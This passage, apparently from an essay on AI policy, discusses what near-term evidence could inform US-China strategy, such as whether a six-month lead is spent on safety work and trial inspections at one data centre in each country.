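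Some of the findings in the table could arrive soon. If American companies gained another six months on their Chinese competitors, we could see whether they used the time to work on safety. The two governments could also test inspections at one data centre in each country, without first agreeing to limit anything. A success would answer some doubts about joint restraint, and a failure would strengthen the case for keeping a lead. Evidence about how either country would behave with a decisive advantage is much harder to get in time, because other countries might no longer be able to respond once they saw it.
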